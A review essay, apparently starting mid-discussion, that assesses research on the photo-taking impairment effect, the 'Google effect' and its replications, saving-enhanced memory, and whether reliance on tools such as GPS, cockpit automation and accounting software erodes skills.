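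The online study's null result is hard to interpret because the study had no group using real cameras, which could have shown whether the online version could detect the effect. Participants may also not have believed that clicking an icon saved anything. If so, they would have treated all the paintings alike.

It also seems to conflict with the screenshot studies, where pressing a button or two impaired memory considerably. Viewing time may explain the difference. Braun and colleagues guaranteed participants 15 seconds of looking after the click, whereas students taking screenshots moved on when they liked. In the computer study, students spent almost the same total time on pictures they only viewed and pictures they screenshotted, so pressing keys left them less time to look. Fabrizio and colleagues reply that other researchers found the impairment with equal viewing time, but those researchers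 used handheld cameras. A screenshot experiment with fixed viewing time would show whether taking screenshots impairs memory for reasons other than shorter viewing.

In *Are we taking too many pictures?* (2024), the instructions people received appeared to matter. Across three laboratory experiments with a mock museum tour, photographing artworks impaired memory when people were trying to remember them, but not in the one experiment where people weren't trying. The paper treats this as evidence against disengagement, which should happen whether or not people are trying to remember. Offloading would explain the result better, since a person who isn't trying to remember has no effort to save. However, Lurie and colleagues and Fabrizio and colleagues both found clear losses in students who did not expect a test. The sixth experiment by Fabrizio and colleagues also compared instructions more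 directly, by varying them within one study, and found no sign that they mattered.

### When people choose what to photograph

The most substantial contrary evidence comes from Barasch and colleagues, who let people choose what to photograph. In their museum study, 294 people toured an exhibit of Etruscan artefacts while listening to an audio guide. Some carried their own phones or cameras and were asked to take at least ten photos, and the rest had no camera. None expected a memory test. When asked to pick the object they had seen from sets of three similar ones, those with cameras were right 67 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for those without. They remembered slightly fewer facts from the audio guide (75 against 78 per cent), but this difference was not significant.

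Three online studies used a video tour of a gallery and an on-screen camera button. Each time, people who could take photos remembered more of what they saw and less of what they heard. Across all the studies, the gain in visual memory was *d* = 0.54 and the loss in memory for sound was *d* = 0.26.

Barasch and colleagues tested offloading directly in one of the online studies, telling some of their 751 participants that the computer would save their photos and others that it would delete them. Visual scores were 84 per cent with saved photos, 86 per cent with deleted photos and 78 per cent with no camera. This is the largest comparison of saved and deleted photos described here, and it provides no evidence that people forget more when they expect to keep the picture. However, it cannot show what causes the impairment, because photography did not impair visual memory in this study.

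In another study, some people only imagined taking a photo whenever they saw something worth capturing. They scored 88 per cent on the visual questions, compared with 90 per cent for people with the camera button and 81 per cent for people who just watched. Looking for something worth photographing therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

People may of course photograph the things they would have remembered anyway. That could explain why camera users remembered the objects they photographed better than the ones they did not, but it cannot explain why they outscored people without cameras on the same questions. In the first online study they did so even on the three objects that people photographed least, by 90 to 79 per cent. (The corresponding breakdown for the museum study is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It gives camera users 86 per cent for photographed objects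 and 76 per cent for the others, but their overall score was 67 per cent.)

Soares and Storm also compared separate groups in 2022 and found an impairment, so that design cannot explain why the effect reversed. The more likely reason is that Soares and Storm's participants had to photograph every painting, while those of Barasch and colleagues chose what to photograph. Earlier work that Barasch and colleagues cite found that people who chose their own photos looked longer and more often at the things they were likely to photograph.

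The preprint *The effect of photo-taking on memory* compared photos that visitors to a real art gallery chose to take with photos they were assigned to take. Two days after a self-guided tour, when visitors had chosen what to photograph, they remembered details of the exhibits they had photographed better than details of those they had not. This benefit could partly reflect their choosing memorable exhibits. Photographing assigned exhibits neither helped nor harmed memory. Because that condition is close to Henkel's design, the lack of impairment raises some doubt about how well the laboratory effect carries over to ordinary visits.

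Factors other than choice may also help. In a conference poster, *Self-Relevance and Enjoyment Reduce the Photo-Taking Impairment Effect*, Kuo and Lin (2026) reported two museum experiments in which selfies and engaging photo tasks improved recognition of pictures. Braun and colleagues mention students in an online lecture who remembered slides better after photographing them, even when the researchers told them which slides to photograph. These results suggest that how people direct their attention while taking a photo matters more than whether they take one.

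Using a camera therefore does not automatically cause disengagement. It may happen when people photograph things on instruction, with little interest in the photos. This describes most of the laboratory studies, and perhaps also the tourist who photographs every painting in a room. A person who photographs one thing they like is more like Barasch and colleagues' participants.

### Could offloading be a habit?

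There is fairly strong evidence that *deliberate* offloading is not the main cause. People forget as much when they delete the photo as when they keep it, and promising them a chance to review it does not make them forget more. Fabrizio and colleagues add that offloading usually leaves memory for gist intact, whereas photography impairs memory for both gist and detail.

Soares and Storm suggested how offloading could still explain the effect. After years of being able to go back to their photos, people may have come to treat a camera as a partner in a transactive memory system, and may automatically make less effort to remember anything they photograph, even when they know the photo is gone. Lurie and colleagues made a similar suggestion, and added that automatic offloading could itself trigger disengagement.

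Their survey gives the idea some support. They asked 306 students why they had taken their latest photos and screenshots. The students had taken 31 per cent of the screenshots and 19 per cent of the photos mainly to store information so that they would not have to remember it. If habit drives the loss, screenshots should harm memory more than photos, as they did in the one direct comparison. However, a habit learned on one's own phone should also be stronger on that phone than on a borrowed tablet, yet the losses on the two devices were almost the same.

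Automatic offloading is also much harder to test. Like disengagement, it predicts worse memory whether or not people keep the photo and whatever researchers tell them about the test. Unlike disengagement, it also predicts that people will do better at something else. Fabrizio and colleagues found no consistent gain and think this counts against automatic offloading, but they concede that the freed-up effort might go into daydreaming, which an arithmetic test would not detect. They also point out that researchers often treat poorer memory for saved material both as an effect of offloading and as evidence that offloading took place. That reasoning is circular and would let offloading explain any memory impairment.

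Researchers could test the role of habit by giving people a camera that repeatedly fails to save anything and seeing whether the memory loss fades over several sessions. They could also have people press the same buttons for a purpose unrelated to storage, such as dimming the screen. If that impaired memory as much as taking a screenshot, a storage habit would not be needed to explain the loss. Experiments with computer files suggest that experience with whether saving works can matter. In one cited by Soares and Storm, people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only after they had learned through practice that saving worked.

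## Do people remember less when they expect to look something up?

People who photograph a painting remember it about equally badly whether they keep the photo or delete it. But people do seem to remember facts they type into a computer less well when they expect the computer to save them. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), a set of four experiments published in *Science*. The term "Google effect" now refers to a tendency to forget what one can easily look up.

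The experiments on recall avoid a problem in the camera studies, where people who took photographs had to operate a device and people who only looked did not. Sparrow and colleagues had students type every fact and varied only what the students believed the computer would do with it. Extra handling of a device therefore cannot explain why the students remembered some facts less well.

Despite the name, nobody in the study searched the internet. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed this out and suggested that writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had similar results.

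### The four experiments

Sparrow and colleagues' first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, rather than how well people remember facts. Harvard undergraduates answered blocks of easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. In this variant of the Stroop task, people tend to respond more slowly when a word's meaning catches their attention. The students were slower with computer words such as "browser" than with general words such as "piano", and Sparrow and colleagues reported that hard questions widened the gap. They took this as a sign that people who lack an answer start thinking about where to look for it.

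People usually mean the second experiment when they refer to the Google effect. Sixty students read and typed 40 trivia statements, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half the students believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed the computer would erase it. Within each half, the researchers asked only some students to try to remember the statements. All the students then wrote down as many statements as they could.

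The two groups who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled 31% and 29% of them, or about 12 statements. The two groups who expected it to save them recalled 22% and 19%, or about eight. Asking students to remember the statements made no reliable difference, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the third experiment, 28 students typed 30 statements and learned after each one whether the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a named folder. They later saw the statements again, some slightly altered, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They were better at recognising the statements they thought were erased, but when asked what had happened to each statement, they were more accurate about the saved ones. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people remember information when they expect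 to lose it, but if they expect to keep it, they remember that it is available.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The computer had supposedly saved two-thirds of the statements, so students who answered "saved" whenever they were unsure would have been right more often about the saved statements, even if they remembered them no better than the others.

The fourth experiment tested whether people remember where information is stored better than the information itself. Thirty-two students typed statements that the computer appeared to save in one of six folders with generic names such as FACTS and ITEMS. They recalled 23% of the statements and 49% of the folders. People cite this result when they say that the internet has led us to remember *where* instead of *what*, and it fits Wegner's theory of transactive memory.

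But the two tests were not equally hard, as Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged. Students had to recall the statements without help, while each folder question reminded them of the statement, for instance by asking where the computer had saved the one about the ostrich. They could also guess among the six folders and be right one time in six, so the share of folders they remembered was nearer (.49 − .17) / (1 − .17), or about .39. The experiment shows that people can remember many locations that nobody asked them to learn, but not that they remember locations better than facts.

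### What the failed replications tested

Sparrow's study has a reputation for not replicating, largely because of a 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) reported a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of the experiments, but not for the other eight, which included Sparrow's.

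The replication repeated one comparison from the first experiment, which tested whether people respond more slowly to computer words than to general words after hard questions. The project's rule was to take the first experiment in each paper that reported a significant effect. Nobody in the replication typed a fact, believed that a computer had saved it, or tried to recall it, so the recall result remains untested. The failure bears only on whether hard questions make people think of computers.

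Camerer and colleagues collected data in two rounds. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, gives p-values of .26 for the first round and .45 for both rounds combined, well above the usual .05 threshold. The catalogue lists the whole 2011 paper under a single outcome, "failed", which is easy to misread as a verdict on all four experiments. KQED's *Recent studies on the "Google effect" add to evidence that the internet* makes a similar mistake by presenting the 2018 project as a verdict on people's tendency to forget information they can look up.

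The replication differed from the original experiment. The original authors did not answer requests for materials, and Wegner had died in 2013, so Camerer and colleagues rebuilt the task from the published description. After seeing the results, the original authors explained that their students had memorised a new six-digit number for every word, whereas people in the replication kept one number in mind for a whole block. They also disclosed that the original sample was 69 people, not 46 as printed. Because the same test statistic implies a larger effect in a smaller sample, the misprint led the replication team to plan for a larger effect than the data supported. Even so, their full sample had about an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

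Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, then repeated the experiment in Germany and addressed most of the objections. Sparrow had argued that computer words chosen in 2006 were out of date, so Hesselmann used newer ones, such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", and checked that people associated them with the internet.

| | Original | Camerer and colleagues | Hesselmann |
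|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 2006 | 2017 | 2019 |
| People | 46 or 69 | 234 | 89 analysed, of 117 |
| Six-digit number | New for each word | One per block | New for each word |
| Times each person saw a word | Probably twice | Four times | Once |
| Slower on computer words after hard questions? | Yes | No reliable difference | No |

After hard questions, Hesselmann's participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to general words. After easy questions, they took 901 milliseconds for computer words and 830 for general words. This larger gap after easy questions is the opposite of the prediction, though the difference between the two gaps was not significant. His data were about five times as likely if hard questions have no special effect as if they have one. He had excluded people over 44 after seeing how old some of his participants were, but including them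 strengthened the evidence against the effect. Of those who answered a question about their habits, 73 per cent said they would normally look up a hard question online, so the null result does not come from a group that never uses the internet.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The degrees of freedom don't match a sample of either 46 or 69 people. The main text reports the key result for only four words, Google and Yahoo compared with Target and Nike, and doesn't explain why the researchers chose them. Each person probably saw each of those words once per block, and a single reaction time is a very noisy measurement. The general words may also have been more common than the computer words. Because people read common words faster, this could explain why students were slower on computer words after both easy and hard questions.

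Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, reports another failure to replicate the colour-naming result, and there is now little reason to believe it. The recall result doesn't depend on it, however, because people could stop trying to remember saved facts without thinking of Google whenever they were stumped.

### Does the recall result hold up?

According to KQED, several researchers at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Psychological Science said they had also failed to replicate the recall result. They did not find that people remembered deleted information better than saved information. Conference reports are hard to evaluate, but these suggest that telling people a computer is saving their work does not always make them remember less.

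Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found a likely reason in 2021. Before the main task, they gave people a practice round that showed either that they could go back to the facts they had saved or that saving did not work. People who had seen saving work later recalled fewer saved facts than deleted ones, but those who had seen it fail showed no such difference. A second experiment repeated the first result with trivia on ten different topics. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* treats the need for practice as a complication in the replication record, and this need does make the effect less general than the headlines implied.

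The same finding also makes the effect easier to explain. Someone who doubts that the computer will keep a fact has good reason to keep trying to remember it. Participants in a psychology laboratory may well have doubts when a stranger tells them that an unfamiliar program is saving some sentences and erasing others. Most people's own phones and computers have saved things successfully thousands of times, so the practice round is probably closer to ordinary life than a stranger's word alone.

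Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, tested both the recall result and the folder result with middle-school pupils. Twenty pupils read 30 statements labelled "Will Be Saved" or "Will Be Erased". They recalled about 25 per cent of the statements marked for erasing and 14 per cent of those marked for saving, and asking them to remember had no effect. The pattern matches the original, but the evidence is weak. Nagam used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither difference would be significant on the usual two-tailed tests. He also treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different pupils.

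His folder experiment is more informative because it removed the original's main flaw. Both kinds of question included a reminder of the topic. For example, the 22 pupils had to give the statement about lightning and say which folder it was in. They recalled 31 per cent of the statements and 35 per cent of the locations, a difference that was not significant. Each location question had five possible answers, so guessing alone would have produced 20 per cent. With so few pupils, the experiment cannot rule out some advantage for locations, but it does not support the two-to-one advantage in the original.

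The order of the questions seemed to matter more. Pupils recalled about 46 per cent of the statements when Nagam asked for the statement first, and about 16 per cent when he asked for the folder first. He suggests that thinking about where information is stored may interfere with retrieving it. If so, the habit of asking "where did I save that?" could make people seem more forgetful. But he used only five statements in each order, so a few hard ones in one set could produce the same gap.

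Experiments with real searches are closer to what people worry about. KQED describes *Information without knowledge*, a 2021 paper in which some people had to find a particular web page through Google and read it, while others received the same text directly. The searchers did worse on a quiz afterwards than those given the text, and worse than people who reached the page by clicking a link. The paper's explanation is that people who see how to find information again are less likely to store it. Another possible explanation is that searching takes more effort than clicking, so people may have had less attention left for reading. Unlike the Santa Cruz experiments, these experiments did not vary whether people expected to be able to return to the text.

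### What the 2024 meta-analysis measured

Gong and Yang's (2024) meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in all, and found a moderate, statistically significant average effect. Few of the studies they describe tested whether people forget what they expect to look up, so the average is limited evidence on that question.

Gong and Yang sorted the studies into five types: cognitive load, cognitive measurement, behavioural phenotype, cognitive self-esteem and psychophysiology. Their examples include studies of whether a nearby smartphone disrupts working memory, whether a smartphone memory-training program helps older adults, whether people understand a text better on paper or on a screen, and how highly people rate their own knowledge after searching online. These studies have no common outcome. For example, a person could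 overrate their own knowledge after a search without having forgotten anything.

The average effects for the five types range from *d* = 0.39 for behavioural phenotype to 1.01 for psychophysiology, but the psychophysiology estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect. Individual effects range from −0.85 to 4.38. An effect of 4.38 would be extraordinary in this field (the average height difference between men and women is usually put at a *d* of between 1.5 and 2), and its citation leads to an article about statistical methods. None of the five averages isolates the difference in recall between saved and erased information.

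Some of the paper's conclusions also go further than its analysis. Gong and Yang write that the effect is more likely on a phone than on a computer and weaker in people who know more, but their published moderator analysis doesn't include device or knowledge. It covers publication year, region, sex, age, sample size and type of study, and only region was significant. They also left out unpublished work, which probably raises the average effect, because researchers at the 2018 conference described failures they had not published. The meta-analysis adds little to the case that saving a fact makes people forget it. The Santa Cruz experiments are better evidence, although there are only two.

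### What people gain by saving

If people put less effort into remembering what they have saved, they should be able to put more into remembering something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone tested this in 2015. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes their experiment, in which 20 students studied pairs of computer files, each containing a list of ten nouns. They studied the first file for 20 seconds, either saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied the second for 20 seconds. They recalled more words from the second file when they had saved the first.

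In another experiment, with 48 students, saving the first file again helped them learn the second, but only when they thought saving was reliable. Storm and Stone also found no benefit when the first file held too little to interfere with learning the second. This suggests that saving helps by reducing interference, in which recently learned words make new ones harder to learn. Someone who has just memorised one shopping list, for example, can learn another more easily if the first is safely on paper.

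Later experiments have supported the finding, which psychologists call saving-enhanced memory. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports the effect in three experiments. One extended it from words to movements, with signs that people encoded the new material better after saving the old. In the third, people also remembered the saved words less well, so better memory for new material can come with worse memory for what was saved. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, found that people benefit even when they save only part of a list. That makes the effect more relevant to daily life, where someone might write down four errands and keep two in mind.

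The screenshot experiments described earlier found no consistent gain of this kind. One possible reason is that they mostly tested recognition of pictures, which may interfere with one another less than lists of nouns studied seconds apart. Another is that taking screenshots harms memory through inattention, in which case it would not free up effort to use elsewhere.

The more obvious benefit of saving something is being able to use it. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combined experiments that compared people with and without an external aid. Unlike the studies in Gong and Yang's collection, these all measured the same outcome, performance on a memory task. Offloading helped more when the experimenters required it than when they let people choose. One possible explanation is that people given the choice sometimes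 rely on memory when they would do better to write things down.

Offloading also made people's scores more alike, especially for adults compared with children, and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later) compared with retrospective memory (recalling something from the past). This may be because a notebook makes up for a poor memory, but scores also bunch together when a task becomes so easy that nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, as happened with the reminders in the circle-dragging task.

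### When people know that a test is coming

In three experiments, each with 172 participants, Grinschgl and colleagues measured the same people's performance with an aid and their memory without it (*Consequences of cognitive offloading*). Participants copied a pattern from a model. They could look back at the model constantly and remember very little at a time, or look less often and hold more of the pattern in mind. Looking back is a form of offloading because it reduces the need to remember, as saving a file does, although here the information is already on the screen.

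In the first experiment, the researchers made it harder for some people to look back at the patterns they were copying. Those people looked back less and did worse on the copying task, but they remembered the patterns more accurately on an unexpected test. Looking back therefore helped people copy the patterns but hurt their later memory of them. Because the researchers controlled how hard it was to look back, the result cannot be explained by people with poor memories choosing to look back more often.

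In the second experiment, people who were warned about the coming memory test still remembered less if they offloaded more. In the third, the researchers forced some people to offload as much as possible, and those who also knew about the test almost completely avoided the harm to memory.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps people who were free to decide how to copy the pattern concentrated on finishing efficiently, even when they knew about the test, while people who had no choice about looking back could put their effort into learning what they saw. The third experiment shows that people can offload heavily and still remember well in the same session. But they may have to set out to learn, and warning them about a test does not always make them do so.

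This may help explain why asking students to remember made no difference in Sparrow's second experiment. Students who believe that information is safely stored may reasonably think they can rely on the stored copy, even when asked to remember the information. They have a clearer reason to learn it if they know they will be tested without the copy.

### Is this a loss or a sensible use of effort?

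Risko (2019), in *Examining the Implications of Internet Usage for Memory and Cognition*, distinguishes two versions of the worry that the internet is changing how we think. The internet might change the basic processes of memory, or change which processes people use for a given task. He describes the second as "more rearranging the furniture, less getting different furniture". For example, someone who expects to have a document later may not rehearse it, although they still could as well as ever.

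The experiments fit the second description. People recalled saved facts less well than deleted ones after learning that saving worked, but recalled both equally well after learning that it didn't. If saving had damaged their memory, a computer's failure to save a file during a practice round would not have repaired it. The loss is item forgetting, and it looks largely like a reasonable response to having a record.

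A rough calculation shows how reasonable. Suppose that people recall a share *m* of the facts they do not save and a smaller share *u* of the facts they do save, and that they can produce a share *s* of the saved facts when the record is available. If the record is available with probability *p*, saving gives them more facts on average when

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u* > *m*, or *p* > (*m* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*)

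Averaging the figures from Sparrow's second experiment gives *m* = .30 and *u* = .205. If a person with the record can produce every fact (*s* = 1), saving is better as long as the chance that the record is available, *p*, is above .095 / .795, or about .12. If people can use only the facts whose folder they remember (*s* = .49, from the fourth experiment), *p* must be above about a third. Searchable files have made this second case less common.

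The calculation counts looking up a fact as equal to knowing it. This is reasonable for a dialling code, but less so for a nurse who needs a dose immediately or a student who has to notice that two facts contradict each other. The student may not look up the second fact at all, because people only look up facts they recognise as relevant.

The bet also goes wrong when people misjudge *p*. When the researchers made the computer fail, the Santa Cruz participants who had learned to trust it had poorer memory of the saved facts and no record of them. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* suggests that older adults may gain the most from external aids, since some kinds of memory decline with age. If so, they may also be the worst affected when an aid unexpectedly becomes unavailable. People who know they will be without the record, as in a closed-book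 exam, can prepare, though the second copying experiment suggests that many will not prepare enough.

An external record can also be wrong even when it is available. Researchers have secretly altered lists that people had stored externally, and some people accepted the altered items as genuine. They were less likely to do so after learning that a list had been tampered with before. Someone who doesn't remember the original has little to check the record against, so the more completely people rely on a record, the harder it is for them to notice its mistakes.

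## Does long use of a tool weaken the skill it replaces?

The experiments on saved facts suggest that people who save one fact can still learn the next. Skills are harder to protect because people maintain them through practice, and a tool that does the work can take that practice away. Drivers, pilots, accountants and schoolchildren all relied on such tools before generative AI, so researchers have had time to look for lasting effects.

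Few studies have followed skilled people who relied on a tool for years and compared them with similar people who didn't use it. Most compare heavier users with lighter ones, so they cannot by themselves show that the tool caused any difference in skill.

### How quickly do skills fade without practice?

In the early 1900s, a researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and practised again for 11 days. Tatel (2023) recounts this and similar self-experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. The experimenters usually did worse at first after a break, but they relearned the skill faster than they had learned it. A drop on the first attempt therefore overstates how much of a skill is permanently lost.

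A well-known estimate of the drop comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 data points from 53 articles. Each data point compared people's performance on a task before and after a period without practice. Tatel reports that people lost almost nothing after less than a day (*d* = −0.01) but a great deal after a year or more (*d* = −1.40). If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations moves an average performer to about the eighth percentile of the original scores.

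The averages between those two figures fluctuate rather than decline steadily. The table gives the 1998 results as Tatel lists them, for 178 data points and with slightly different end points. It also gives the accuracy results from Tatel's own analysis of studies published up to 1998, which covers only skills that involve movement, such as typing.

| Time without practice | 1998 analysis, average *d* (data points) | Movement skills only, average *d* (data points) |
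|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 results, people had lost more skill after a few days than after one to three months. Skills are unlikely to recover without practice, so the studies at each interval probably differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used. The figure for more than a year, −1.4, comes from only three data points. Long disuse can clearly weaken a skill a lot, but that figure is a poor guide to how fast any particular skill will fade.

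The published version of Tatel's full analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on far more data, with 1,344 effects from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations with each month of disuse, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. These estimates start from the end of training, so someone who has done a job for twenty years may well lose the skill more slowly.

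### Why using a tool differs from stopping

A person who stops typing gets no practice, but a driver who follows satellite navigation still steers, watches the road and sees which way the car turns. A pilot using autopilot still has to monitor the instruments. Tool users may also sometimes do the whole task themselves, and the 2025 analysis lists occasional practice as something that may slow the decline. A user can even learn from a tool, for example by working out a sum and then checking it on a calculator.

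However, using a tool may be worse than taking a break in one respect. People who return to a job after two years away expect to be rusty, as do their colleagues, but people who have used a tool throughout may have no warning that their skill has weakened, because their finished work looks as good as ever.

The decay figures therefore show what could happen if a tool removed all practice, but not how much practice a given tool removes. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a mathematical model of reliance to the 1998 results. This assumes that handing a task to a tool has the same effect as not doing it, and that assumption has to be tested separately for each tool.

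### Satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed each driver to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use.

The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without guidance. In the first, twelve paths led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. The researchers showed the paths in pairs, and the drivers learned which path in each pair led to an object. Some learned where the path lay among the landmarks, and others learned a rule such as "go left at the pyramids". The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that following the rule could lead to the wrong path but knowing the layout still led to the right one. Everyone took this probe test twice. After the second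 maze, the drivers drew a map and described the landmarks they had used or noticed.

About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back for a follow-up they had not originally planned. Many had moved away or could not be reached, and 13 returned. The table shows how GPS use correlated with the first scores of all 50 drivers and with the change in scores among the 13.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and first score (50 people) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 people) |
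|---|---|---|
| First probe | −0.22 † | 0.05 |
| Second probe | −0.08 | −0.68 † |
| Both probes together | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Map drawing | −0.22 † | −0.52 † |
| Use of a spatial strategy | −0.20 † | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 † | −0.32 † |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 † | −0.57 |

(† marks the correlations that Dahmani and Bohbot count as significant. The table leaves out four measures of learning speed and errors, none of which had a significant link with GPS hours.)

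Most of the correlations link heavier GPS use to worse navigation, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed intervals. On a conventional two-tailed test, a correlation among 50 people has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and none in the first column does. Among 13 people, with the study's two control variables, it has to reach about 0.60, and only the second-probe result does.

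That result is also hard to interpret. Among the 50 drivers, those with more GPS experience scored lower on the first probe, but experience had almost no relation to scores on the second. Among the 13, the pattern was reversed. Dahmani and Bohbot regard the second probe as partly a test of whether people learn from their mistakes, so results on the two probes could differ, but with only 13 people, this difference could also be due to chance. The map-drawing result is more consistent across the two groups, though smaller.

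Poor navigators might also use GPS more because they get lost. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavier users did not rate their sense of direction any lower (*r* = 0.07). But the drivers' ratings did not reliably predict how well they did in the mazes. Those who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did worse on its second probe, and the ratings had no significant relation to any measure in the second maze. People could therefore use GPS more because they navigate poorly, without rating themselves as poor navigators. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, so it could be strongly negative, strongly positive or zero.

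Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined results from 18 of them. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of an environment (*r* = −0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (*r* = −0.25). It was not significantly related to wayfinding, meaning how well people reached their destinations (*r* = 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41).

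The wayfinding average is weak evidence about skill loss, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS. Tests of how well people know an environment are better evidence. All five correlational studies found that heavier GPS users knew less. Of the six experiments comparing people who used GPS with people who did not, two found that GPS users learned less about the place, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. This is roughly what we would expect if people with weaker navigation skills choose to use GPS more, but it isn't proof, because the experiments mostly covered a short period of learning, while the correlational studies reflected years of habit.

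The experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) comes closer than the others to testing skill loss. It compared people who used GPS for three months with people who had no aid, and tested their wayfinding before and after. It found no difference in wayfinding or in the ability to judge directions. However, Miola and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, and three months may be too short for a well-practised skill to fade.

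Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, analysed data from 817 adults in the United States, many more than Dahmani and Bohbot tested. Participants played a phone game in which they studied a map, closed it and steered a boat to a series of goals. People who relied more on GPS took routes of about the same length as people who relied on it less (β = −0.03, where β is the change in route length, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of reliance). The interval around this estimate ran from −0.08 to 0.03, so any link between reliance and performance in this game is probably very small. The researchers measured reliance with nearly the same questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot, but it covers only the past month, so it could miss the effects of earlier use.

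People who doubt their sense of direction may use GPS more, which could explain some of the link between GPS use and self-rated sense of direction. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. They had learned to find their way before GPS became common, so their results are weak evidence about people who have always had it.

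### Pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how long use of cockpit automation affects pilots' ability to fly by hand. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using the automatic systems in some parts of the flight and flying by hand in others. In the hardest condition, they flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded the share of tasks in which pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

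The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

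The finding about hand-flying is more secure than the one about cognitive skills. If pilots fly well by hand after years with an autopilot, automation has not destroyed that skill, though it may have dulled it. Poor performance on the cognitive tasks is harder to explain, because Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, or compare them with similar pilots who had always flown by hand. The cognitive tasks may be harder, or some pilots may never have learned them well, which would be forgone learning rather than skill loss.

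Werfelman nevertheless writes that automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in these skills. The experiment supports a causal claim only about what happens when someone turns the automation off during a flight, because it did not vary how many years the pilots had spent with automation. Researchers would learn more by testing people's unaided work before and after they start using a tool, as some have since done with doctors who use AI.

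Skill loss is still a plausible explanation. According to Krakauer, the 1998 analysis found the same pattern, with cognitive skills fading faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies. A pilot gets some practice at navigation by predicting the next turn before the autopilot makes it, but very little if their mind wanders.

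### Accountants

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT service firm whose managers took away the software it had used to account for fixed assets, which are things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. If a firm buys a server for €12,000 and expects it to last four years, for example, it might record a cost of €3,000 each year. Software can apply such rules to every asset and adjust the accounts when the firm sells one or throws it away, so an employee may see the correct totals for years without working one out.

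The software seemed to work well, but managers decided to stop using it. This disrupted employees' daily work and the firm's processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that the employees had lost skills while the software was in use, and that nobody could see the loss until the software was gone.

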